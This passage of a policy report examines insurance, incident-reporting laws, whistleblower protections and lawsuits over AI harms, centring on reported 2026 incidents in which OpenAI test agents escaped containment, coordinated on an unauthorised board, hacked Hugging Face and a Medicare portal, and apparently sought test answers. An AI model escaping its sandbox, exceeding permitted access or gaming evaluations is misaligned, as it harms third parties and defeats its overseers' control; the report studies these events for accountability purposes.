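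W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions.

Insurers worry more about thousands of claims with the same cause than about one big claim. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 10,000 losses at once.

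A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects

10,000 × 0.1% × $1 million = $10 million

in claims. If the claims are independent, it will almost never see more than $20 million in a year. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the claims come from a fault in that model. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. Hardly any insurer could survive that, and no amount of care in choosing clients would help.

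An insurer that excludes AI losses from a policy protects itself but no longer has a reason to inspect the business's AI systems. The business then bears those losses itself, so it has more reason to be careful, unless it has too few assets to pay the damages it would owe.

In some cases the new exclusions remove little coverage, because standard general liability policies stopped treating electronic data as property years ago. Even before the new clauses, the hotel chain's policy would probably not have paid for the linen supplier's deleted invoices, and the chain would have needed a separate policy for cyber risks or professional errors.

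### Cover for AI agents

There is now a small market for insurance against AI risks that ordinary policies leave out. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from faulty AI tools. According to the *Financial Times*, Armilla's policy pays out for a mistake only if the tool performed worse than the insurer initially expected.

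Under such a policy, Air Canada might have collected nothing for its chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares unless the chatbot had been getting worse. That condition is a reasonable way to limit moral hazard, because a company can't insure a tool it already knows is bad. But it means the policy doesn't cover the rare, isolated failure that a buyer probably fears most.

Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines a safety standard for AI agents, tests against it, and insurance for agents that pass. If a company has to pay when an agent it tested fails, it has the incentive to report accurately that Gujarat's auditors lacked. That incentive is weaker if the company earns a commission on each policy while other insurers pay the claims.

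None of this comes close to covering a catastrophe. Insurers have met that problem before, with nuclear power.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American companies would not build nuclear reactors without protection from the cost of a major accident, and insurers had no claims history to help them price that risk. Private insurers would jointly offer at most $60 million in coverage. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy this coverage, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped liability at the total of $560 million.

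Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. An operator must now buy $500 million of insurance for each reactor site from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, whoever caused the accident. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly

$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion

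before a surcharge for legal costs. The operators' liability ends there. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but not to pay them in full.

The act also simplifies claims. The operator's cover extends to its suppliers, so victims don't need to work out which company made a faulty part. In a serious enough accident, operators must give up most defences based on fault. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

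Cristian Trout argues for adapting this model to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, and require them to insure against that liability. Only the developers would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue. He expects insurers to study how such accidents might happen, monitor their clients and press for stricter regulation, as they have with reactors.

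Pooling risk gives companies a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because operators had seen that one careless company could hurt them all. A similar pool might lead AI developers to share what they learn from accidents, which they now have commercial reasons to keep secret.

One objection to a cap is that it subsidises the risk. The public or the victims bear any losses above $15.5 billion, so operators have no financial reason to care how large those losses are. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that this subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor. That estimate relied on decades of study of how reactors fail, and nobody could make a comparable one for AI.

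How much a liability cap weakens deterrence depends on how much the company could pay. A cap of $15.5 billion would not weaken deterrence for a start-up with too few assets to pay a judgment that large, and compulsory insurance would greatly increase the amount available to its victims. But the cap would protect a company the size of Google from damages it could afford to pay. A legislature could adopt the insurance requirement and the pool without the cap, or set the cap according to a company's size.

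The pool itself would be harder to copy. Reactor operators can share a loss among about 95 reactors, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord contributed $158 million each, they would raise less than $1 billion. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise about $2.5 billion. They can afford it, but they compete fiercely and might resist paying for a rival's mistakes or opening their laboratories to a rival's inspectors.

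Finally, the Price-Anderson Act has always worked alongside a federal regulator that licenses every reactor, inspects it and can order it to shut down. Insurers add a financial incentive to existing rules, and they can inspect a reactor that stays in one place and has a known design. An AI model is harder to inspect because it may run on millions of machines and change every few weeks. Compulsory insurance would still be useful for accidents that AI companies could pay for with some help, such as a hacking agent shutting down a hospital group. For harms too large for any insurer to cover, a government would have to inspect or restrict the models itself.

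## How incidents come to light through reporting duties and whistleblowers

A government can inspect or restrict a dangerous model only if it learns that something has gone wrong. The company running the model usually finds out first, but it has good reason to keep quiet, because reporting its own failure gives evidence to people who may sue or fine it.

### When silence is cheaper than reporting

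Let *C* be what an incident costs a company once it becomes known, in damages, fines and lost customers. A company that reports the incident pays *C*. A company that stays silent pays only if somebody else discovers the incident, which has probability *q*, but it may then owe an extra penalty *P* for concealing it. If the company cares only about money, it reports when

*C* < *q*(*C* + *P*)

Suppose an agent's break-in would cost its developer $10 million, and there is a 20% chance that anyone else will trace it. Without a penalty for concealment, silence costs $2 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the penalty would have to exceed

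*C*(1 − *q*) / *q* = $10 million × 0.8 / 0.2 = $40 million

A legal duty to report affects this calculation mainly through the penalty for breaking it. It may also raise *q*, because an employee who knows about the incident can now point to a broken law. Partial immunity reduces what the company pays if it comes forward. The table illustrates these changes, again with invented figures.

| Rule | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
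|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 20% × $10m = $2m | $10m | Silence |
| $1m penalty for concealment | 20% × $11m = $2.2m | $10m | Silence |
| $50m penalty | 20% × $60m = $12m | $10m | Reporting |
| $15m penalty, and a company that reports pays only 40% of *C* | 20% × $25m = $5m | $4m | Reporting |
| $1m penalty, but a 95% chance of discovery | 95% × $11m = $10.45m | $10m | Reporting |

A small penalty deters only if discovery is nearly certain, and discovery depends a good deal on the victim. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that its agent was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A victim with poorer logs might not have noticed the intrusion.

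Immunity looks attractive in the table because the table doesn't show who bears the loss. A regulator that waives its own fine gives up some money and some deterrence. If the law also waived damages, the victim would lose compensation so that the information could be obtained.

### What aviation offers in return for a report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

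The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

A pilot who has made a mistake can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes identifying details, then warns other crews about the hazard. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

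The bargain suits pilots, who mainly fear losing their licences. An AI company may worry more about damages and lost customers, which a regulator can't waive. It would also be harder to keep the company anonymous, because only a few developers could have trained the model that broke into a large software platform, while thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart.

Under a separate arrangement with the FAA, an airline can usually avoid a fine if it discloses a violation before the FAA discovers it, stops it immediately and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let it keep flying the uninspected aircraft for several days. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. Offering companies leniency in exchange for disclosure can therefore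 work, but somebody has to check that the company has fixed the problem.

A regulator could reduce fines for an AI developer that reports an incident quickly and tells the victims, without limiting the victims' right to damages. Existing laws mostly offer developers confidentiality instead of lower fines.

### The duties in California, New York and the EU

California's law on the most advanced models has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

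- somebody gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

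"Catastrophic" means much the same as in the Illinois act. The developer must notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The first report can be short, and the developer can amend it later.

State officials may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). But the report is exempt from California's public records law, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments.

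The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and two sets of European rules. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers of the most capable models can meet a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents.

| | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
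|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | Anonymised yearly summary | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
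| Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish | Set by each member state |
| Code of practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the underlying duty |

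Article 73 will have little effect until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duty in Article 55.

The definitions of a reportable incident probably matter more than the deadlines. In California, an agent that broke into a company and copied all its customer files would not automatically trigger a report. The 15-day reporting period would begin only if somebody died or was injured, the damage was enormous, or the agent had also deceived its own developer.

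### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026 with a wider definition and much larger penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

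The bill applies to a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A covered incident could be:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
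- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

A company that broke these rules could owe up to $2 million for each day of the violation, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. A daily penalty suits this problem because it makes longer concealment more expensive. For the developer in the earlier example, the penalty needed to exceed $40 million, which it would do after 20 days of silence at $2 million a day. The department would also have to consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily, a small version of aviation's bargain. As in California, the reports would be exempt from public records laws.

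All four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) When the sponsors announced the bill, they cited the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers.

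The exclusion is easier to understand given that the attack did not prompt the drafting. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The exclusion is also sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour every day, and a duty to report all of it would overwhelm the department and discourage testing.

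A court might read the exclusion narrowly, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. Congress could settle this by excluding only what stays inside the test environment.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also make developers of the most capable systems report safety incidents (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Its original text would have stopped states from imposing new reporting duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*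 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, now plans to keep stricter state laws and expand incident reporting.

### The Medicare breach

None of these laws is why Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. The dates below come mainly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

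- 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia): An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from a health agency and failed. It then hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.
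- 10 September: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours.
- 15 September: The agency confirmed the security flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.
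- Late September: Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public.
- 6 October: Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.
- 23 November: The responsible minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It still waited at least 29 days after discovering the breach before telling anyone in the Australian government. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is understandable, and it is why California lets a developer amend its first report. He told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify victims even when it has only partial information. It had already alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks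 ‘not good enough’*.

The breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and no published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The Kill Switch Act might not have covered it either, since OpenAI says the breach happened during an evaluation. If that act had applied, OpenAI would have reported the breach 14 days late and faced penalties of up to $28 million.

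Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. So OpenAI disclosed a breach it might have kept secret, which the simple inequality doesn't predict. It may have felt a duty to the victim. But silence had also become riskier by September, because investigators and journalists were looking closely at its agents and many of its staff presumably knew about the review. The company has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, though California alleges that it made only some of those incidents public.

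OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for old incidents, so two days of searching cost as much as California's maximum fine. If a reporting duty begins when a company discovers an incident, the company has a reason not to look for old ones. Legislators could avoid this by also requiring developers to monitor their agents as they run, which Kwon says OpenAI now does during tests.

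The released emails show that the recipient of a report may also want to keep it quiet. Services Australia's head of information security told the minister's office that he would seek an agreement that neither side's consent alone would be enough for OpenAI to publish anything. He had a fair reason to want the flaw fixed first, but an agency whose own website was insecure also has a motive to avoid embarrassment. It is therefore risky to let a company report only to its victim.

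Australia is considering a mandatory reporting regime, which OpenAI says it would support. The government has set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. At the time of the October hearing, the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law.

### What it costs an employee to speak

Employees make it harder for a company to keep incidents quiet, but an employee who speaks up may lose her job, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. Former employees could also face a financial risk. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

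Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. They wanted companies to drop such agreements, provide anonymous ways to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate public warnings when those channels failed.

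Their main legal complaint was that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes or other violations, but most of the dangers that worried them were not illegal. A developer might train a model that could help someone make a weapon, and secure the model poorly, without breaking any law.

SB 53 partly addresses this complaint. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company's conduct is lawful. It also may not enforce a contract that prevents such a report. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

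However, the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, managers or certain colleagues, but not to journalists or outside safety groups. The danger must also be catastrophic. An engineer who thinks a gap in a test network's security would let an agent read a government's files, but do nothing worse, might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which requires her to have reasonable cause to believe somebody has broken the law.

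The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects a wider group of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Someone who has reported to an authority and seen no proper response within the time limit, usually three months, is still protected if she goes to the press. She can go to the press immediately if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. But the directive only covers reports of breaches of EU law, or at least of conduct that defeats its purpose, so it doesn't cover a danger the AI Act doesn't address. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

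The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create federal protection for current and former employees and contractors in the United States, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category would cover a good deal of dangerous but lawful conduct. As drafted, the bill protects reports to managers, regulators and Congress, but not to newspapers.

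Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in November. The House version had been in committee without a vote since May 2025.

Lost equity remains a problem under all these laws. A court can order a company to compensate an employee it dismissed unlawfully, though they may disagree about the value of shares she had not yet earned. An employee who resigns to speak freely gives up the shares she has not yet earned, and she has no claim because nobody has retaliated against her.

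### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

The researchers and the company give incompatible accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still access from earlier work. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI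 safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders called this "a significant breach of trust" in a statement quoted in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also wrote that the company doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns.

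Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, which it has not published. Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 might not help them, because METR is neither a government authority nor their employer. They would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI was really punishing them for warning their managers about a catastrophic danger. Developers are now promising to let outside evaluators into their offices, and those evaluators will depend on staff who feel free to answer their questions. A legislature could protect those conversations by adding approved evaluators to the list of people an employee may inform.

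A company can also ignore a warning. OpenAI ignored concerns that employees had raised about security when the company tested its models, according to reporting by *The New York Times* carried by The Indian Express. The article doesn't specify who warned whom, or whether better security would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

Legal experts told the *Times* that a court could find a developer negligent if it ignored such concerns and a hack then caused damage. A written warning is good evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm. That gives managers a reason to act on warnings, but also to discourage staff from writing them down.

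## Public enforcement after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI over the July 2026 attack, so the main attempts to hold OpenAI accountable have come from public bodies. Some of them can demand evidence without first suing, and some can ask a judge to order the company to change how it tests its models.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents in the test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they were active for about two and a half days. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI said that several models took part, chiefly an internal research model with reduced safeguards. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI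 After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the intruders opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. The company reported no effect on its other public models and datasets.

### Letters, hearings and a federal inquiry

A coalition of 15 states told OpenAI in a letter that its actions may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. The states demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant records, protect employees who reported misconduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

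OpenAI didn't have to obey the letter, but after receiving it, the company could hardly claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit. An American company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for deleting any. This duty matters for agents' logs, which companies may otherwise delete routinely.

Congress can go further by summoning witnesses and issuing subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, Axios reported. A Senate committee can't fine OpenAI or order it to change a test, so its influence comes from publicity and the laws it might propose. METR testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’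 summer hacking spree* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have prompted it, though the FTC may well examine the attack now. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports that the inquiry was likely to escalate.

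The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices and can order a company to hand over documents. It generally can't fine a company for a first breach of that broad rule. Instead, it usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its behavior, and each violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000. FTC investigations are confidential until they end in a complaint or a settlement, so outsiders can't judge what this one has achieved.

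### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, its commercial arm. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first any state has brought over the cyberattacks.

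In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. He says OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

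California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, according to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK.

The 80 incidents may include cases in which an agent merely reached a website it should not have visited, so the figure is not a count of successful break-ins. OpenAI may also still have been checking some of the incidents, so its failure to disclose them all does not prove concealment. But Reuters noted that in September the company had published a policy of leaning towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", which is hard to reconcile with more than 50 undisclosed cases. A state with legal powers learned of those cases within a few weeks.

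California says it learned little else. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), it also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. The lawsuit now lets Bonta's lawyers question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask the judge to punish a refusal to produce documents.

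#### Unfair competition

California relies on two old, general bodies of law that don't mention AI. The first is its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

To show a fraudulent practice, the state must prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. As in the eight states' lawsuits over ChatGPT, it does not have to prove that the statements caused any particular person's loss. The case will depend partly on how specific OpenAI's promises were. A court may treat "we take safety seriously" as too vague to be false, but it can check a claim that somebody constantly watches every test against the logs.

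California also argues that letting agents into other people's systems without permission was itself an unlawful or unfair practice. On this claim, OpenAI can dispute what it knew beforehand. Bonta's best evidence may be OpenAI's own warnings about the danger of AI-powered cyberattacks, which he says go back nearly a decade.

#### Public nuisance

The second theory is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something a whole community or a considerable number of people are entitled to enjoy. Blocking a road is the traditional example. California argues that unsafe tests could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than good to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

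American courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was poisonous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids, partly because it thought that law should not be used to regulate products.

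Nuisance looks like the harder of Bonta's two claims. Lead paint was in a huge number of homes, while the known victims of OpenAI's agents are a limited number of organisations, and OpenAI can say that it has since tightened its controls. The state can reply that it need not wait for harm before asking a court to remove a danger, but it would have to show that the danger continues.

An incident on 20 September may help it do so. California alleges that, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

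#### What California wants, and OpenAI's answer

Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the nuisance. That would mean monitoring its agents and testing them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties.

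An order about testing could do more good than the money, but a judge would have to write it precisely. The parties would argue for years over a phrase like "adequate safeguards". An order requiring training runs to stop automatically when an agent leaves its permitted network would be much easier to check, and would have addressed the two-hour delay in September.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the big AI developers have found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company also pointed to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

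Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own systems hacked into places they should not have, and OpenAI has published more about its failure than many companies would. These facts count somewhat in OpenAI's favour, but American courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the two tugs towing them had no radios and missed the warning. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Although that was a negligence case, his reasoning applies just as well to an industry that tests hacking agents without watching them closely.

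Private groups are asking for more. A few days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. They want the companies to pause further AI development. Unlike an attorney general, a private group usually has to show that the conduct injured it or its members.

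### What $2,500 per violation could add up to

California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the most the Unfair Competition Law normally allows. The statute doesn't define "violation", so the total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as one.

Courts have sometimes counted many violations in a single case. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, the trial judge counted individual brochures and other communications as separate violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation.

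The table applies several methods to OpenAI. Its last column assumes revenue of $70 billion a year, which Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources. The figure of 100,000 in the last row is invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for two defendants | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 | 3 minutes |
| An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million | 26 minutes |
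| An action that Hugging Face reconstructed from its logs | 17,600 | $88 million | 11 hours |
| A misleading statement shown to one Californian | 100,000 | $500 million | 2.6 days |

The first total is less than OpenAI says it spends in a day searching for old incidents. The last total is a large sum even for OpenAI, and it would be ten times larger if a million people had seen the statements. Although the state sued because of the attack, its deception claim could therefore be worth far more than its claim about the attack.

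The judge can also set a lower amount per violation. Courts must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, along with the defendant's wealth, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Counting each of the agents' 17,600 actions as a separate violation would be hard to defend, because the number reflects how software works more than how badly OpenAI behaved.

### Why criminal law fits badly

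A person who deliberately broke into Hugging Face would probably face prosecution. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended to run a hacking test, which is legal. OpenAI has written that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". If that describes the July attack, nobody had the intent that the crime requires.

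In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the internet and crashed thousands of computers. He said he had never meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant the program to enter computers without permission, and he did. An OpenAI engineer who believed that the agents were confined to a test network did not mean them to enter computers without permission.

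Hugging Face's investigators believe the intruder was looking for the test's answers, while METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Either aim would be a motive in a human, but nobody can prosecute an agent. A company normally commits a crime through the acts and intentions of its employees, so a prosecutor can't simply combine an agent's aim with an engineer's carelessness to prove the company's intent.

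Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has warned that autonomous systems may leave victims without perpetrators. This problem is narrower than Matthias's responsibility gap, because the company may still owe damages or civil penalties. It does not arise when somebody tells an agent to break into a particular company, since that person has the necessary intent.

A developer that keeps running such tests could perhaps acquire the intent, because criminal law often treats people as intending a result if they know that it is practically certain. But more than 80 losses of control are few compared with the billions of past runs that OpenAI has been searching for incidents, so escape from any one run was very far from certain, even if an escape from some run was to be expected. Prosecutors would have a better argument if a company repeated the same test in the same environment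 after watching its agents break out.

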